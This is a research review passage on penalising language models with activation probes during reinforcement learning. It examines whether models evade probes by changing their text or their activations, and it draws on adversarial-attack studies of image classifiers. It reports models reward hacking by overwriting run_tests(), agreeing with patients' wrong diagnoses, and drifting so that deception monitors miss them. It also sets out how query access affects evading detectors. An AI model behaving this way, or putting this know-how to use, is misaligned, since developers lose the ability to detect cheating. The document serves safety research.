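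Prasad and colleagues chose a frozen copy for this reason when they trained Gemma to correct or retract its invented facts. After 360 training steps, they checked whether the reward probes would also work on the trained model's own activations. For each invented fact, the model wrote 32 repairs, and the probes picked the one they scored highest. The share of successful repairs was about the same whether the activations came from the frozen copy or the trained model. This suggests that the probes still ranked the repairs well, but the test used one seed and couldn't detect a uniform drop in the scores, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

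In a blog post about the work, Prasad and colleagues concluded that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't support this comparison because changing the representations earned no reward. A test of which was easier would need a reward that either change could raise, such as one from a probe on the current model. The experiment does show that writing better repairs was easier for the model than writing bad ones that fooled the probe. The researchers confirmed this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, grade the repairs. They also say that further training might change the result.

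The 50-degree turn on Mistral shows that frozen copies do not stop all drift. On Llama, the original probe's AUROC at every layer stayed within 0.03 of its value in a run without a harm penalty, and activation length stayed within 3% of normal. Mistral's probes lost more AUROC in the final layers. Since such changes could not raise the reward, they were probably side effects of learning to write different text.

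Because a frozen copy reads only the text, it also misses anything the trained model has learned since the copy was made, and any reasons for an answer that never appear in the text. In Fel and colleagues' ranking, the copy belongs at level 5 because it is a different model from the one in training. It can still use knowledge that the text doesn't state. The frozen Gemma, for example, had information in its activations about whether a claim was true. But as training continues, the copy probably becomes a less faithful guide to the model it is supposed to monitor.

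The models trained on these rewards were safer but less helpful. On safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, Fel and colleagues found that models trained on rewards from a frozen copy refused 14% to 20% of the time, compared with 2% to 10% for models trained through the probe. The researchers selected only models that answered at least 80% of these prompts, and three of the four models trained on difference-of-means rewards answered exactly 80%. On similar prompts not used for selection, the Mistral model trained with the frozen copy answered 67%, down from 91% before training. Part of its advantage in harm scores may therefore come from refusing more often.

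After training the models on the puzzles, the researchers tested them all on a new task, chess problems where a forbidden file contained the best move. Models trained on their own probe scores solved 48% to 60% of the problems honestly, and those trained on scores from the separate model solved 71%. Almost none of them opened the file. Since the separate scoring model was also much larger, the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from freezing it or from its size.

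### When a new probe fails too

Whenever a language model experiment here fitted new linear probes after training against a probe, the new probes could still find the concept. Fel and colleagues also fitted small nonlinear networks after training on harmful requests. The AUROC of these networks was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than that of new linear probes, and the gap was similar in models trained without a harm penalty. If the concept had moved into a form that linear probes miss, the gap should have been larger after training against the probe.

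Among the language models, new probes did worst after a run that used no probe in training. When Wehner and Fritz chose the preference pairs with a text classifier, new probes had an AUROC of 0.770 after training, compared with 0.926 when a single probe had chosen the pairs. They suggest that choosing pairs with a probe encourages the model to keep the features the probe uses. It's unclear how this would happen, because the training receives only the choice between two replies and no information about activations. The model trained with the classifier also gave toxic replies only 11% of the time, which leaves few toxic examples for fitting or testing a probe. The difference may also be noise, since there was only one seed.

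Linear probes can fail, however. Fel and colleagues trained a small artificial network to make predictions from several inputs, one of which it was not supposed to use even though the task still rewarded using it. They found the direction in the activations that encoded this input, removed that direction, and continued training. When they did this only once, the network immediately began to encode the input in another direction, which a new linear probe could find.

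Mathematically, the new encoding grows at a rate proportional to how much the missing input would help reduce the network's remaining errors. Training restores useful information by any available path, and nothing in the process rewards hiding the input from a probe.

The outcome changed when the researchers found and removed the direction repeatedly. With at least 20 training steps between removals, linear probes could predict 90% to 93% of the variation in the input (an R² of 0.90 to 0.93). With ten steps or fewer, linear probes could predict almost none of it (an R² of at most 0.014), but a nonlinear probe reached 0.99. The network was also still using the input. Its accuracy was 80%, close to the maximum of 80.6%, and it could have reached only 65.2% without the input.

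The network had learned to store roughly the product of the forbidden input and a permitted one. Suppose the forbidden input u and the permitted input c are each +1 or −1, equally often and independently, and the activations contain c and the product p = u · c. Whether u is +1 or −1, p is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The averages of p and c are therefore the same for both values of u, and no weighted sum of the two can separate those values. But multiplying them gives p · c = u · c² = u, because c² is always 1. Both a nonlinear probe and the network's next layer can do that multiplication.

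Fel and colleagues found a related effect in DINOv2, an image model. They trained it to classify birds while a method called LEACE removed linear information about the background from one layer. At that layer, a new linear probe detected the background with an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe exceeded 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. A developer who tried only new linear probes at the original layer would have concluded that the information was gone.

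In other runs, where the researchers penalized the same image model for relying on the background when it classified birds, the model does seem to have lost the information. With the penalties that gave the most accurate classifiers, both the original probe and a new nonlinear one failed at the last layer, which the researchers interpret as erasure. A failed probe is less worrying in that case, because the model can't base its answer on information it no longer has.

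The artificial network and the LEACE experiment provide a concrete mechanism for Nanda's worry about repeated refitting, but under harsher conditions than the language model runs. Removing a direction blocks all the linear information in it, while Libon and colleagues' penalty stops once an activation is far enough on the right side of the boundary. The artificial network also trained for thousands of steps on a task that required the forbidden input. A long run in which cheating earns the task reward and the developer keeps refitting the probe would be closer to those conditions than any of the language model experiments here.

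Even where new probes work well, fitting one requires labelled examples of the behaviour. People can label harmful answers by reading them. But to label a lie about information only the model has, the developer would already have to know that the statement was a lie, which is what the probe was meant to detect.

The stored text in these tests is also easier to label than a trained model's own output, and detecting harm in the two may be different tasks. One of Libon and colleagues' models was asked for a bomb tutorial and wrote a harmless recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Libon and colleagues take this as evidence that the harmful concept remained detectable, but it could also mean that the probe responds partly to dangerous-sounding words. Such a probe could score well on a collection of harmful answers and still miss harmful behaviour that the model describes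 in ordinary language.

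## Whether score-only rewards change activations or only text

In the experiments by Fel and colleagues and by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, the original probe kept most of its accuracy on stored text when training used only its scores. But in the coding task of Wong and colleagues, the model's activations evaded the probe after training with a probe penalty in the reward. Wong and colleagues note that this contradicts *The Obfuscation Atlas*, where Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe penalty added no drift beyond what ordinary training causes.

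### Three tasks with a loophole

Earlier studies often had to push a model towards cheating with prompts, extra training or a penalty on long answers. Wong and colleagues designed three tasks in which Qwen3-4B, with its chain of thought turned off, would learn to cheat through ordinary reinforcement learning alone. They repeated each setting with ten random seeds, which mainly change the order of the training problems.

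The coding task has 992 programming problems, of which the model could solve about 20% before training. The prompt names the function that evaluates the program, run_tests(), which the model can overwrite. Some of the models' replacements did nothing, and others printed the results without checking them. The researchers counted a run as cheating once answers that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones. All ten runs without a detector reached that point.

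In the medical task, the model answers patients' questions from an online forum, each followed by a leading question that suggests a diagnosis. Half of the suggestions are wrong. An answer earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reply, or half a point for agreeing with a wrong suggestion from the patient. Models learned to agree with patients, although correct answers scored higher. The third task rewards short biographies for detail, accuracy and quality, but counts detail double. Without a detector, the average score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while accuracy fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

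In both tasks, an ordinary probe penalty failed to reduce the cheating, but the probes were weak to begin with. On test answers from the medical task, the probe had an AUROC of 0.65 and caught only 18% of the answers that agreed with a wrong suggestion. A model can evade such a probe by writing more of the text that the probe already misses, so these failures are little evidence that the model changed its activations to evade detection. The drift measurements come from the coding task.

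### What happened in the coding task

The researchers used two probes there, both at layer 22 of the model's 36. In each probe, a small network processes the activations at each token, and a weighted average turns the results into one score between 0 and 1 for the whole answer. They chose this design because simpler probes, which averaged over all tokens or used only the last one, became easy to evade as answers grew longer.

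The ordinary probe was trained on general examples of deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance. On coding answers it had an AUROC of 0.84, and at the threshold used in training it caught 51% of the cheating and wrongly flagged about 10% of other answers. The in-domain probe was trained on the coding task itself, with data from the original model and from three of the runs that had learned to cheat without a detector. It had an AUROC of 0.98 and could catch 92% of the cheating.

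To separate the two kinds of evasion, the researchers measured representation drift, averaged over the answers that the model in training wrote.

With the ordinary probe in the reward, most runs still ended in cheating. In all of them, activation evasion appeared after text evasion, and both appeared within the first 200 of the 400 steps. A researcher who looked only at the final model would see both kinds of evasion and could easily assume that the changed activations had made the cheating possible.

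The in-domain probe suppressed cheating much better. The researchers used it on the three seeds whose earlier runs had supplied its training data and on the other seven. None of the runs on those three seeds ended in cheating.

| Runs | Average drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| In-domain probe, new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |
| In-domain probe, original three seeds | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
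| Runs that collapsed into useless answers | −0.62 | −0.80 to −0.45 |

A drift of −0.24 means that the same answers scored 0.24 lower, on average, on the trained model's activations than on the original's. Whether that drop lets an answer evade the probe depends on its original score. The ordinary probe's threshold was 0.48, so an answer that falls from 0.6 to 0.36 avoids the penalty, while one that falls from 0.9 to 0.66 still triggers it. The average also covers runs with different amounts of drift. In cheating runs where the scores drifted, the drift typically reached about −0.4.

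Wong and colleagues see the zero on the original seeds as a sign that a probe must target a run's behaviour very specifically to prevent evasion. Few developers could use such a probe, since they would have to let a training run go wrong, build the probe from it, and repeat the run with the same data in the same order. The difference between the first three seeds and the other seven is also hard to explain, because the cheat was the same in both groups. According to an appendix, the in-domain runs used a set that included easier problems, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the ordinary probe's.

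The last row of the table comes from a few runs where the models stopped attempting the problems. One answer only printed "Hello, world!". It scored 0.14 on the trained model, with a drift of −0.70, so it would have scored about 0.84 on the original model. The reward listed for this answer implies a penalty of about 6 times the score, so the changed activations reduced the penalty from about 5 points to less than 1. Text evasion can't explain that reduction, because both scores are for the same text.

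### What the drift figures leave open

Since scores can't fall below 0, how far they can drift down depends on what the model writes. A drift of −0.32 on new seeds requires answers that average at least 0.32 on the original model. On the original seeds, the activations may have stayed the same, or the model may have been writing answers that already scored close to 0. The answers' average scores on the original model would help distinguish these cases.

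Average drift can also grow without any further change in activations. Suppose a model writes two kinds of cheating answer equally often, and both score 0.8 on the original model. Some accident of training lowers the first kind's score to 0.3 and leaves the second at 0.8, so the average drift is −0.25. The first kind now receives a smaller penalty, so the reward selects for it and it becomes more common. Once the model writes only that kind, the average drift is −0.5, although the score of each answer has stayed the same since the accident.

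Testing both models on a fixed set of stored answers avoids this problem. Wong and colleagues report such a test for one run, where they had lowered the ordinary probe's threshold to catch more cheating. The model never learned to cheat, so the flags the probe raised on about 60% of its answers at the start were all false. Over 400 steps the flags almost disappeared, while the average drift gradually reached −0.2. When the researchers then applied the probe to stored answers from the earlier cheating runs, its recall had fallen from 89% before training to 48% afterwards.

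This is the most worrying result in the study because the run looked like a success. Cheating never appeared, and the probe became more accurate on the model's own answers as its false alarms disappeared. A developer would have discovered the damage only by checking for drift or testing the probe on examples of cheating from outside the run. But the test covers a single run and measures recall at a fixed threshold. If the scores of honest and cheating answers fell by similar amounts, a lower threshold would repair the probe.

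### Drift without a detector

Ordinary training can also make an old probe fail, so to show that the penalty caused the drift, the researchers would need to compare these runs with runs on the same task without a detector. They trained ten such runs, but the paper's text gives no drift figure for them.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fitted to a model fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 steps of continued training, and recommends recalibrating any probe that monitors a model still in training. Reinforcement learning also changes activations. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks a model's features, which are recurring patterns in its activations that a separate network has learned to identify. During training, the overlap between the active features and those of the original model fell steadily from 1 to 0.716, so more than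 a quarter of the active set had changed. Neither result implies that a particular probe's scores will fall, but both show that a change after training is not enough to determine what the penalty did.

Taufeeque and colleagues made the missing comparison. Their models wrote short Python functions and could see the test that would score them. Because of a length penalty, hard-coding the expected answer earned more reward than solving the problem. Without any probe in the reward, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Adding a probe penalty did not increase the drift.

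They also found a plausible reason for the fall in the deception probe's scores. The models may have stopped representing hard-coding as deceptive, which would lower the scores even though nothing had rewarded the models for lowering them. After training, the models more often described hard-coding as acceptable, and a new probe trained on this task could still detect it perfectly.

Three other results from Wong and colleagues suggest that learning to cheat doesn't explain all of the drift they found. In runs that dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, models still learned to cheat but showed no drift. However, those models trained only on answers that the probe had passed, so their scores had less room to fall. Drift also appeared in runs where cheating never took over, including the run with the lowered threshold and some in-domain runs on new seeds.

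The pattern across layers also suggests that the penalty itself lowered the probe scores. The researchers had trained probes at five layers on the same data, but used only the layer 22 probe in the reward. After training, scores had fallen substantially at layer 22 and somewhat at layer 18, had not changed at layer 9, and had risen slightly at layers 27 and 35. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, ordinary reinforcement learning changed later layers more, with the largest change in any feature growing from 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 to 0.060 at layer 27, the last one measured. The two studies measure different things, but a side effect of ordinary training would probably affect layers 27 and 35 too, and there is no obvious reason for it to centre on the layer with the penalty.

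These results make it likely that the penalty caused some of the drift, but they do not show how much. The evidence that a stronger penalty causes more drift is weak. Across the settings Wong and colleagues tried, drift tended to be greater where the penalty made up more of the reward, but the correlation was only −0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Those settings also changed how often the models cheated.

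The pattern across layers is mildly encouraging for developers. When Fel and colleagues passed gradients through a probe, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. When they detached the score, the original probes lost accuracy mostly near the penalized layer, and a second probe at layer 27 would still have given high scores to cheating answers.

### Why the studies might disagree

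*No, detached linear probes won't save us*, the critical post about *The Obfuscation Atlas*, attributes the absence of drift to short training. This fits the coding task, where drift came after text evasion. But the length of training doesn't separate the studies that found drift from those that didn't. Wong and colleagues saw it within 200 steps, or 51,200 sampled answers. Fel and colleagues sampled more answers than that in each puzzle run, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for 720 steps, yet the original detectors still worked in both studies. The number of steps is only a rough measure of the amount of training, because learning rates and batch sizes differ between studies, but longer training alone is a poor explanation for the drift.

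The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation for the disagreement. In Taufeeque and colleagues' task, ordinary training had already reduced the general probes to roughly the level of guessing, so a penalty could do little further damage. Learning to overwrite tests, as in Wong and colleagues' task, may cause much less drift by itself, which would make the effect of a penalty easier to see. Both findings could then be correct, but the claim that a penalty adds no drift would hold only where ordinary training has already caused a lot. The missing figure for Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs would test this. A figure close to zero would mean that the penalty caused most of the drift in their task, while one close to −0.24 would mean that their result agrees with *The Obfuscation Atlas*.

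Differences between the probes explain less. The ordinary probe's training examples came from a collection that Taufeeque and colleagues also used, so the training data can't be very different. Wong and colleagues' probe contains a small network and Fel and colleagues' probes are linear, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu's main detector is also a network and still worked after training on rewards.

The studies may disagree partly because they measure damage differently. On harmful requests, Fel and colleagues found that the original probe had almost the same AUROC after training on its scores as after training with no penalty. Wong and colleagues lack this no-penalty control, but they measure scores and recall, which could reveal a uniform fall in scores that would leave AUROC unchanged. The two results may therefore be compatible, although the difference in measures can't account for Ustaomeroglu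 and Qu's findings, because they kept their thresholds fixed.

It also matters whether the probe reads activations from the model being trained or from a frozen copy. Wong and colleagues used the model being trained, because a developer would most likely do the same in large-scale reinforcement learning. They point out that many earlier studies used a frozen copy, where drift in the trained model's activations can't affect the reward.

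Another difference is whether the model can earn a high reward honestly. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe failed to flag. They attributed about 70% of the probe's loss in recall to changed text and the rest to changed activations. In Fel and colleagues' puzzles, by contrast, honest solutions soon earned nearly the full reward. Their penalty also shrank as the rewards within a group of answers became more alike, and disappeared when the rewards were equal, so little of it may have remained once the model had learned to solve the puzzles.

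The run in which cheating never appeared complicates this explanation, because honest answers were available and the detector scores fell anyway. Most of the honest answers were flagged at first, so the model could earn more by lowering their scores, just as a cheating model could with its cheating answers. The drift may depend on whether the detector penalizes the answers that earn the task reward, honest or not. If so, a detector with many false alarms could cause drift even in a model that behaves well.

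### How a detached penalty could lower scores

None of these differences explains how a reward could lower the score of a fixed answer, since the update contains no gradient through the probe. The toy example suggests one mechanism, an overlap between the weights behind the text and those behind the score. Let A(y) be the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the average for its group. A plain policy gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by

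Δθ = η · E[ A(y) · ∇log p(y; θ) ]

For a small step, the score s of a stored answer z changes by the dot product of this update with the gradient of the score:

Δs(z) ≈ η · E[ A(y) · ( ∇log p(y; θ) · ∇s(z; θ) ) ]

The inner dot product is positive when making y more likely also raises the score of z. A penalty lowers A(y) for flagged answers. If their dot product with z is positive, training against them also lowers the score of z, and a stronger penalty lowers it further.

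Such an overlap is plausible if the activations that the probe responds to also help cause the behaviour. Suppose that a pattern in layer 22 makes the model more likely to overwrite its tests. Training can make overwriting rarer by weakening that pattern. If someone then feeds a stored cheating answer to the trained model, the pattern will be weaker than before and the probe's score will be lower. Training will have lowered the score without any calculation of how the score depends on the activations. If the task reward later makes cheating common again through other patterns, the probe may no longer detect it.

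The sign of the overlap may vary between tasks, models and probes, which could help explain why the published results differ. Critics of detached scores can also use this mechanism to partly answer the argument from rotation, because a reward can move the weights in directions that change both the text and the score.

Alternatively, drift could start by chance and the reward could then favour the affected answers. This requires a probe on the model being trained. Selection could then increase the average drift of the model's own answers, as in the example with two kinds of cheating. It would have less effect on a fixed set of stored answers, where the mix of answers can't change. Recall fell from 89% to 48% on stored answers, so such selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation in that run.

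### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The easiest test would be to pass the answers from the ten coding runs without a detector through the original and trained models, then compare the drift with that of the penalized runs. The comparison should also use stored answers, because the two groups write different text.

A full experiment would train three groups on the coding task. The first would have no detector, the second would receive a penalty computed from a frozen copy of the model, and the third would receive a penalty computed from the model being trained. No gradients would pass through the probe in any group. The results should differ depending on whether score-only rewards change the model's activations or only its text.

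| Cause of drift | Frozen-copy penalty compared with no detector | Current-model penalty compared with frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the task or the cheat | No extra drift | No extra drift |
| Overlap between penalized text and probe scores | Extra drift on stored answers | About the same drift |
| Chance drift that the reward then favours | No extra drift | Extra drift, mainly on the model's own answers |

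More than one cause could be at work, and the penalty will also change how often the models cheat. The researchers would therefore need to compare runs with similar amounts of cheating, or include a control group in which the penalty falls on random answers at the same overall rate. They should report both raw scores and AUROC, to distinguish a shift in scores that a new threshold would fix from a decline in the detector's ability to rank cheating answers above others.

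A further experimental group could apply the penalty to a probe at another layer, such as layer 27, and keep the other probes for measurement. If scores then fell most at that layer, it would be hard to argue that the fall was a side effect of learning the task. If layer 22 still changed the most, the pattern across layers in the original study would be much weaker evidence that the penalty was responsible.

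Fel and colleagues compared frozen-copy and current-model rewards on harmful requests and found almost no difference in the original probe's AUROC. But they ran only one seed per setting, and the reward came entirely from the probe, so nothing rewarded the model for being harmful. The coding task would be a harder test because cheating earns the task reward.

Drift varied widely between seeds, so the number of runs matters. If the interval for the ordinary probe was calculated from its ten runs, the standard deviation was a little under 0.2. About ten runs per group would then usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.24 in average drift. Detecting a difference half as large would take 30 to 45 runs per group. Each run took Wong and colleagues 8 to 12 hours on one H200, a high-end AI chip, so three groups of 40 runs would take about 1,000 to 1,400 chip-hours. They did 670 training runs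 for their paper and have released the code for all three tasks.

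## How much gradients lower the cost of finding an evasion

Researchers have compared the two routes for longest on image classifiers. In these studies, each search looks for an adversarial example, which is an image altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but that the classifier mislabels. This resembles finding an evasion, since both involve looking for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The studies also counted how often each search queried the classifier, so they offer the most direct evidence of how much work gradients save.

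### Levels of access

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) groups searches by the information they use. Gradient-based searches need the classifier's weights to compute how changing each pixel would affect the output. Score-based searches use only the numbers the classifier returns, such as a 70% probability of "cat". Decision-based searches use only the final label. Transfer-based searches need neither the target's weights nor its scores. The researcher trains a substitute classifier on similar data, uses its gradients to create images, and tests whether those images also fool the target.

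Training against a detector can give similar levels of access to it. An attached score provides gradients, while a reward proportional to a detached score provides only scores. The all-or-nothing penalty that Wong and colleagues normally used provides only verdicts, as does screening.

### The price of one gradient

*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, describes the standard way to compare such searches, which is to treat the function as a black box and count the queries a method makes before it reaches a given accuracy. A zeroth-order query returns the function's value at a point, and a first-order query also returns the gradient.

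Suppose a smooth score f depends on d numbers, collected in a list **x**. Its gradient is a list of d slopes, one for each number. A search that sees only scores can estimate them by finite differences, changing one number at a time by a small amount h:

slope i ≈ [ f(**x** + h**e**ᵢ) − f(**x**) ] / h

Here **e**ᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The method needs one query at **x** and one for each of the d changes, so a single gradient for a layer with 4,096 activations takes 4,097 queries.

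Backpropagation computes all 4,096 slopes in one backward pass through the calculation. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that this takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times as much, however large d is. At d = 4,096, finite differences therefore take about 1,400 to 2,000 times as much computation as backpropagation. Backpropagation needs extra memory to store intermediate results from the forward pass for use in the backward pass.

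Without gradient access, a search against a linear probe would have to do the extra work of estimating the slopes only once, because the slopes of the probe's score, before σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, are the same at every point. The slopes of a nonlinear detector change as **x** changes, so the search would have to estimate them again after each step.

### Random directions

A score-based search can also move without measuring every slope. It draws a list **u** of d random numbers from a normal distribution, moves a small distance μ along it, and compares the two scores:

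**g** = [ f(**x** + μ**u**) − f(**x**) ] / μ · **u**

For small μ, the average of **g** over all possible draws is the true gradient. A single draw is nearly all noise, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Averaging N draws reduces the noise, and the squared cosine of the angle between their average and the true gradient is roughly N/(N + d + 1). With a well-chosen step size, a step along this average makes about that fraction of the progress of a true gradient step.

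| Directions averaged | Angle from true gradient | Steps to match one gradient step | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89° | 4,098 | 8,196 |
| 64 | 83° | 65 | 4,226 |
| 1,024 | 63° | 5 | 5,126 |
| 4,096 | 45° | 2 | 8,195 |

None of these choices needs fewer queries in total than finite differences, but they let the search start making progress after 2 or 65 queries instead of 4,097, and stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake.

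The table agrees with the general theory. According to *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025), random-direction methods need at most d times as many iterations as gradient descent on convex functions, which have no false minima to trap a search. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, express the penalty as a factor of at most √d in the convergence rate. For d = 4,096, the error after a given number of steps could be up to 64 times larger. The error in their setting shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so offsetting a 64-fold increase takes 64², or 4,096, times as many steps.

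*Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the extra factor of d is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, for convex functions with limited slopes. This holds even for methods that choose queries at random or adapt them to earlier answers, and even when every score is exact.

But the proof concerns the hardest functions of this kind, and many are easier. *Gradientless Descent* (Golovin, Karro and colleagues, 2019) analyses functions that depend on only k combinations of their d inputs. When such a function is smooth and has a single well-defined minimum, the number of queries the paper's method needs grows in proportion to k but only with the logarithm of d. If a detector's score depends on a few features of the text or activations, an estimate based on the total number of dimensions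 could greatly overstate the protection from withholding gradients.

### Searches with limited queries

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested a classifier that was much easier to fool than the size of its input suggests. The classifier, Inception-v3, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each photograph has 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. Measuring the slope for each number with two queries would take 536,406 queries per gradient. The researchers instead estimated the gradient using random directions, and tried to make the classifier give each photograph a particular wrong label.

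| Information returned | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the attacker could see all the probabilities, a typical search succeeded after about 2% of the queries that finite differences would need for one gradient. Each estimate used about 50 queries, so by the formula above it was more than 89 degrees from the true gradient. The search still worked because the noise pointed in a new direction at each step and mostly cancelled, while the part along the true gradient accumulated.

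Hiding the probabilities made the search about 230 times longer. Most small changes to an image don't change its label, so the researchers estimated a slope by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the label they wanted appeared. At the time, one commercial image service charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 predictions. At that rate, the median search would cost about $28 with probabilities and $6,500 with labels alone. Hiding the probabilities would deter someone with little money, but it didn't fix the classifier's mistakes.

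Brendel and colleagues used labels differently, in a search that starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only steps that leave the label wrong. On ResNet-50, another photograph classifier, the search used 1.2 million forward passes and no gradients. DeepFool, a fast gradient-based method, used 7 forward and 37 backward passes. A more thorough gradient-based method by Carlini and Wagner used 16,000 of each.

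The label-only search produced changes slightly larger than DeepFool's and smaller than those of the Carlini–Wagner method. If forward and backward passes count equally, gradients reduced the number of passes by a factor of about 27,000 in one comparison and 38 in the other. The saving depends heavily on which gradient method is the baseline, so a single figure would be misleading. The label-only search also needed far fewer passes than its full run to reach changes that people could not see, since much of the run went into making those changes smaller.

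### Detectors of altered images

The closest precedent for evading a probe is *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017). With full access, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the detection methods they studied, which came from seven papers. One method used a small network that took its input from the classifier's inner layers, much as a probe does. On small colour photographs, fooling both the classifier and this detector required changes 34% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone, but people still could not see them.

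They then tested evasion without access to the target detector's weights. They trained two detectors of the same kind on separate halves of the data, made images that fooled one, and tested them on the other. On handwritten digits, 84% of the images also fooled the second detector. Making the changes 28% larger raised this to 98%. The search never queried the second detector, so hiding its scores as well would have made no difference.

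*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that adversarial examples transfer more readily between models whose gradients point in similar directions. For a linear probe, the gradient is the weight vector. Suppose two probes have weight vectors of equal magnitude, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. The smallest input shift that lowers the first probe's score by 1 lowers the second's by 0.8. If the vectors are perpendicular, the same shift has no effect on the second probe. Keeping a probe out of training therefore protects it from such a shift only if its weight vector points in a sufficiently different direction from that of the probe used in training.

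Gradient access did not guarantee success on the first attempt. One detector switched off random parts of the classifier and measured how much the output varied. It caught 60% of the altered images from Carlini and Wagner's first search, because the search's loss function gave the optimizer poorly scaled gradients. A different loss function raised the success rate to 98%. The detector still made the search harder, because changes to colour photographs had to be about five times larger to evade it, but they remained imperceptible.

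Poor scaling could also make a language model probe look harder to evade than it is. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when σ's output is 0.5 but about 0.00005 when the input is 10. If a developer trains against the score after σ, the probe's gradient is largest for answers scored near 0.5 and almost zero for those scored near 1. A run could then show little activation evasion just because the gradient was tiny. The penalty that Libon and colleagues used avoids this problem because its slope is constant for every token it penalizes.

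### Defences that hid their gradients

Some defences for image classifiers make the classifier's gradients hard to use, by accident or on purpose. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference, all claimed to be robust against someone with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially.

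One of the defences, thermometer encoding, replaced the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that a value of 0.66 became six ones and four zeros. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient is zero. Against an earlier search designed for this encoding, the classifier still labelled 50% of the altered images correctly. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the label but a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The resulting gradients were only approximate, but accuracy fell to 0%.

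"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" argues that a defence is no more robust if it only makes the search take ten seconds instead of one. The defence that held up best in the paper's tests was adversarial training, which generates altered images during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. It does not hide its gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs against the strongest search tested.

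Brendel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using only the labels a network outputs. Defensive distillation trains a network to give such extreme probabilities that their gradients almost vanish, which had cut the success of gradient-based searches from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Their label-only search still found adversarial examples. The changes it needed were only slightly larger than for an undefended network on handwritten digits, but their squared size roughly doubled on colour photographs.

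Together, these studies show that withholding gradients increased the work needed to find a classifier's mistakes, sometimes by a factor of thousands, but did not remove the mistakes. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the search may have missed mistakes that exist.

### Image classifiers since 2018

*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports that later methods reduced the number of queries needed by searches that use only labels by one to three orders of magnitude. Some methods search a smaller space than the image's pixels. For example, *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) changes a compressed description of the image and then converts it back. This fits Golovin and colleagues' result about functions that depend on only a few combinations of their inputs.

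The number of queries also doesn't fully measure how hard an evasion is to find. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that a security system may suspend an account after too many flagged queries. Their searches triggered 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags than existing attacks, but some needed many more queries overall. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because a flagged answer loses reward but doesn't end the run, and the penalty provides information about the detector.

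Gradient problems still mislead researchers. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of exactly zero in classifiers that read marks on ballots. These zeros were unintended and came from the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Researchers now have routine checks for such problems. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a new defence, compares the gradient's predictions with measured changes in the loss along random directions. Close agreement suggests that the gradient is usable and that a failed gradient search is evidence of robustness.

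A defence can pass such checks and still be hard to defeat. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One mostly hid its gradients and failed against searches designed to work around the hidden gradients. Another, which reconstructed more realistic images, kept most of its accuracy even against searches that used the true gradients.

The level of access matters a great deal against the most robust classifiers. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports results for four such classifiers of photographs. AutoAttack, a standard set of tests that relies mainly on the target's gradients, succeeded on 26% to 28% of images, while a method that used a substitute model succeeded on fewer than 1%. The substitute method also received no scores from the target, so the gap reflects the value of all access to the target, not just gradients. Still, a detector that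 is already robust may gain more from secrecy than a weak one.

### Text, activations and weights

Three differences make these results an uncertain guide to language models. The first is that text is discrete. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can only be replaced by a different token. The gradient predicts the effect of a small change, so its prediction can fail for a change as large as replacing a token. Suppose that a score depends on a single number e as (e − 0.3)², and that the only available tokens have e = 0 and e = 1. At e = 0 the slope is −0.6, which predicts that moving to 1 would lower the score. Instead the score rises from 0.09 to 0.49, because its lowest point lies between the two tokens.

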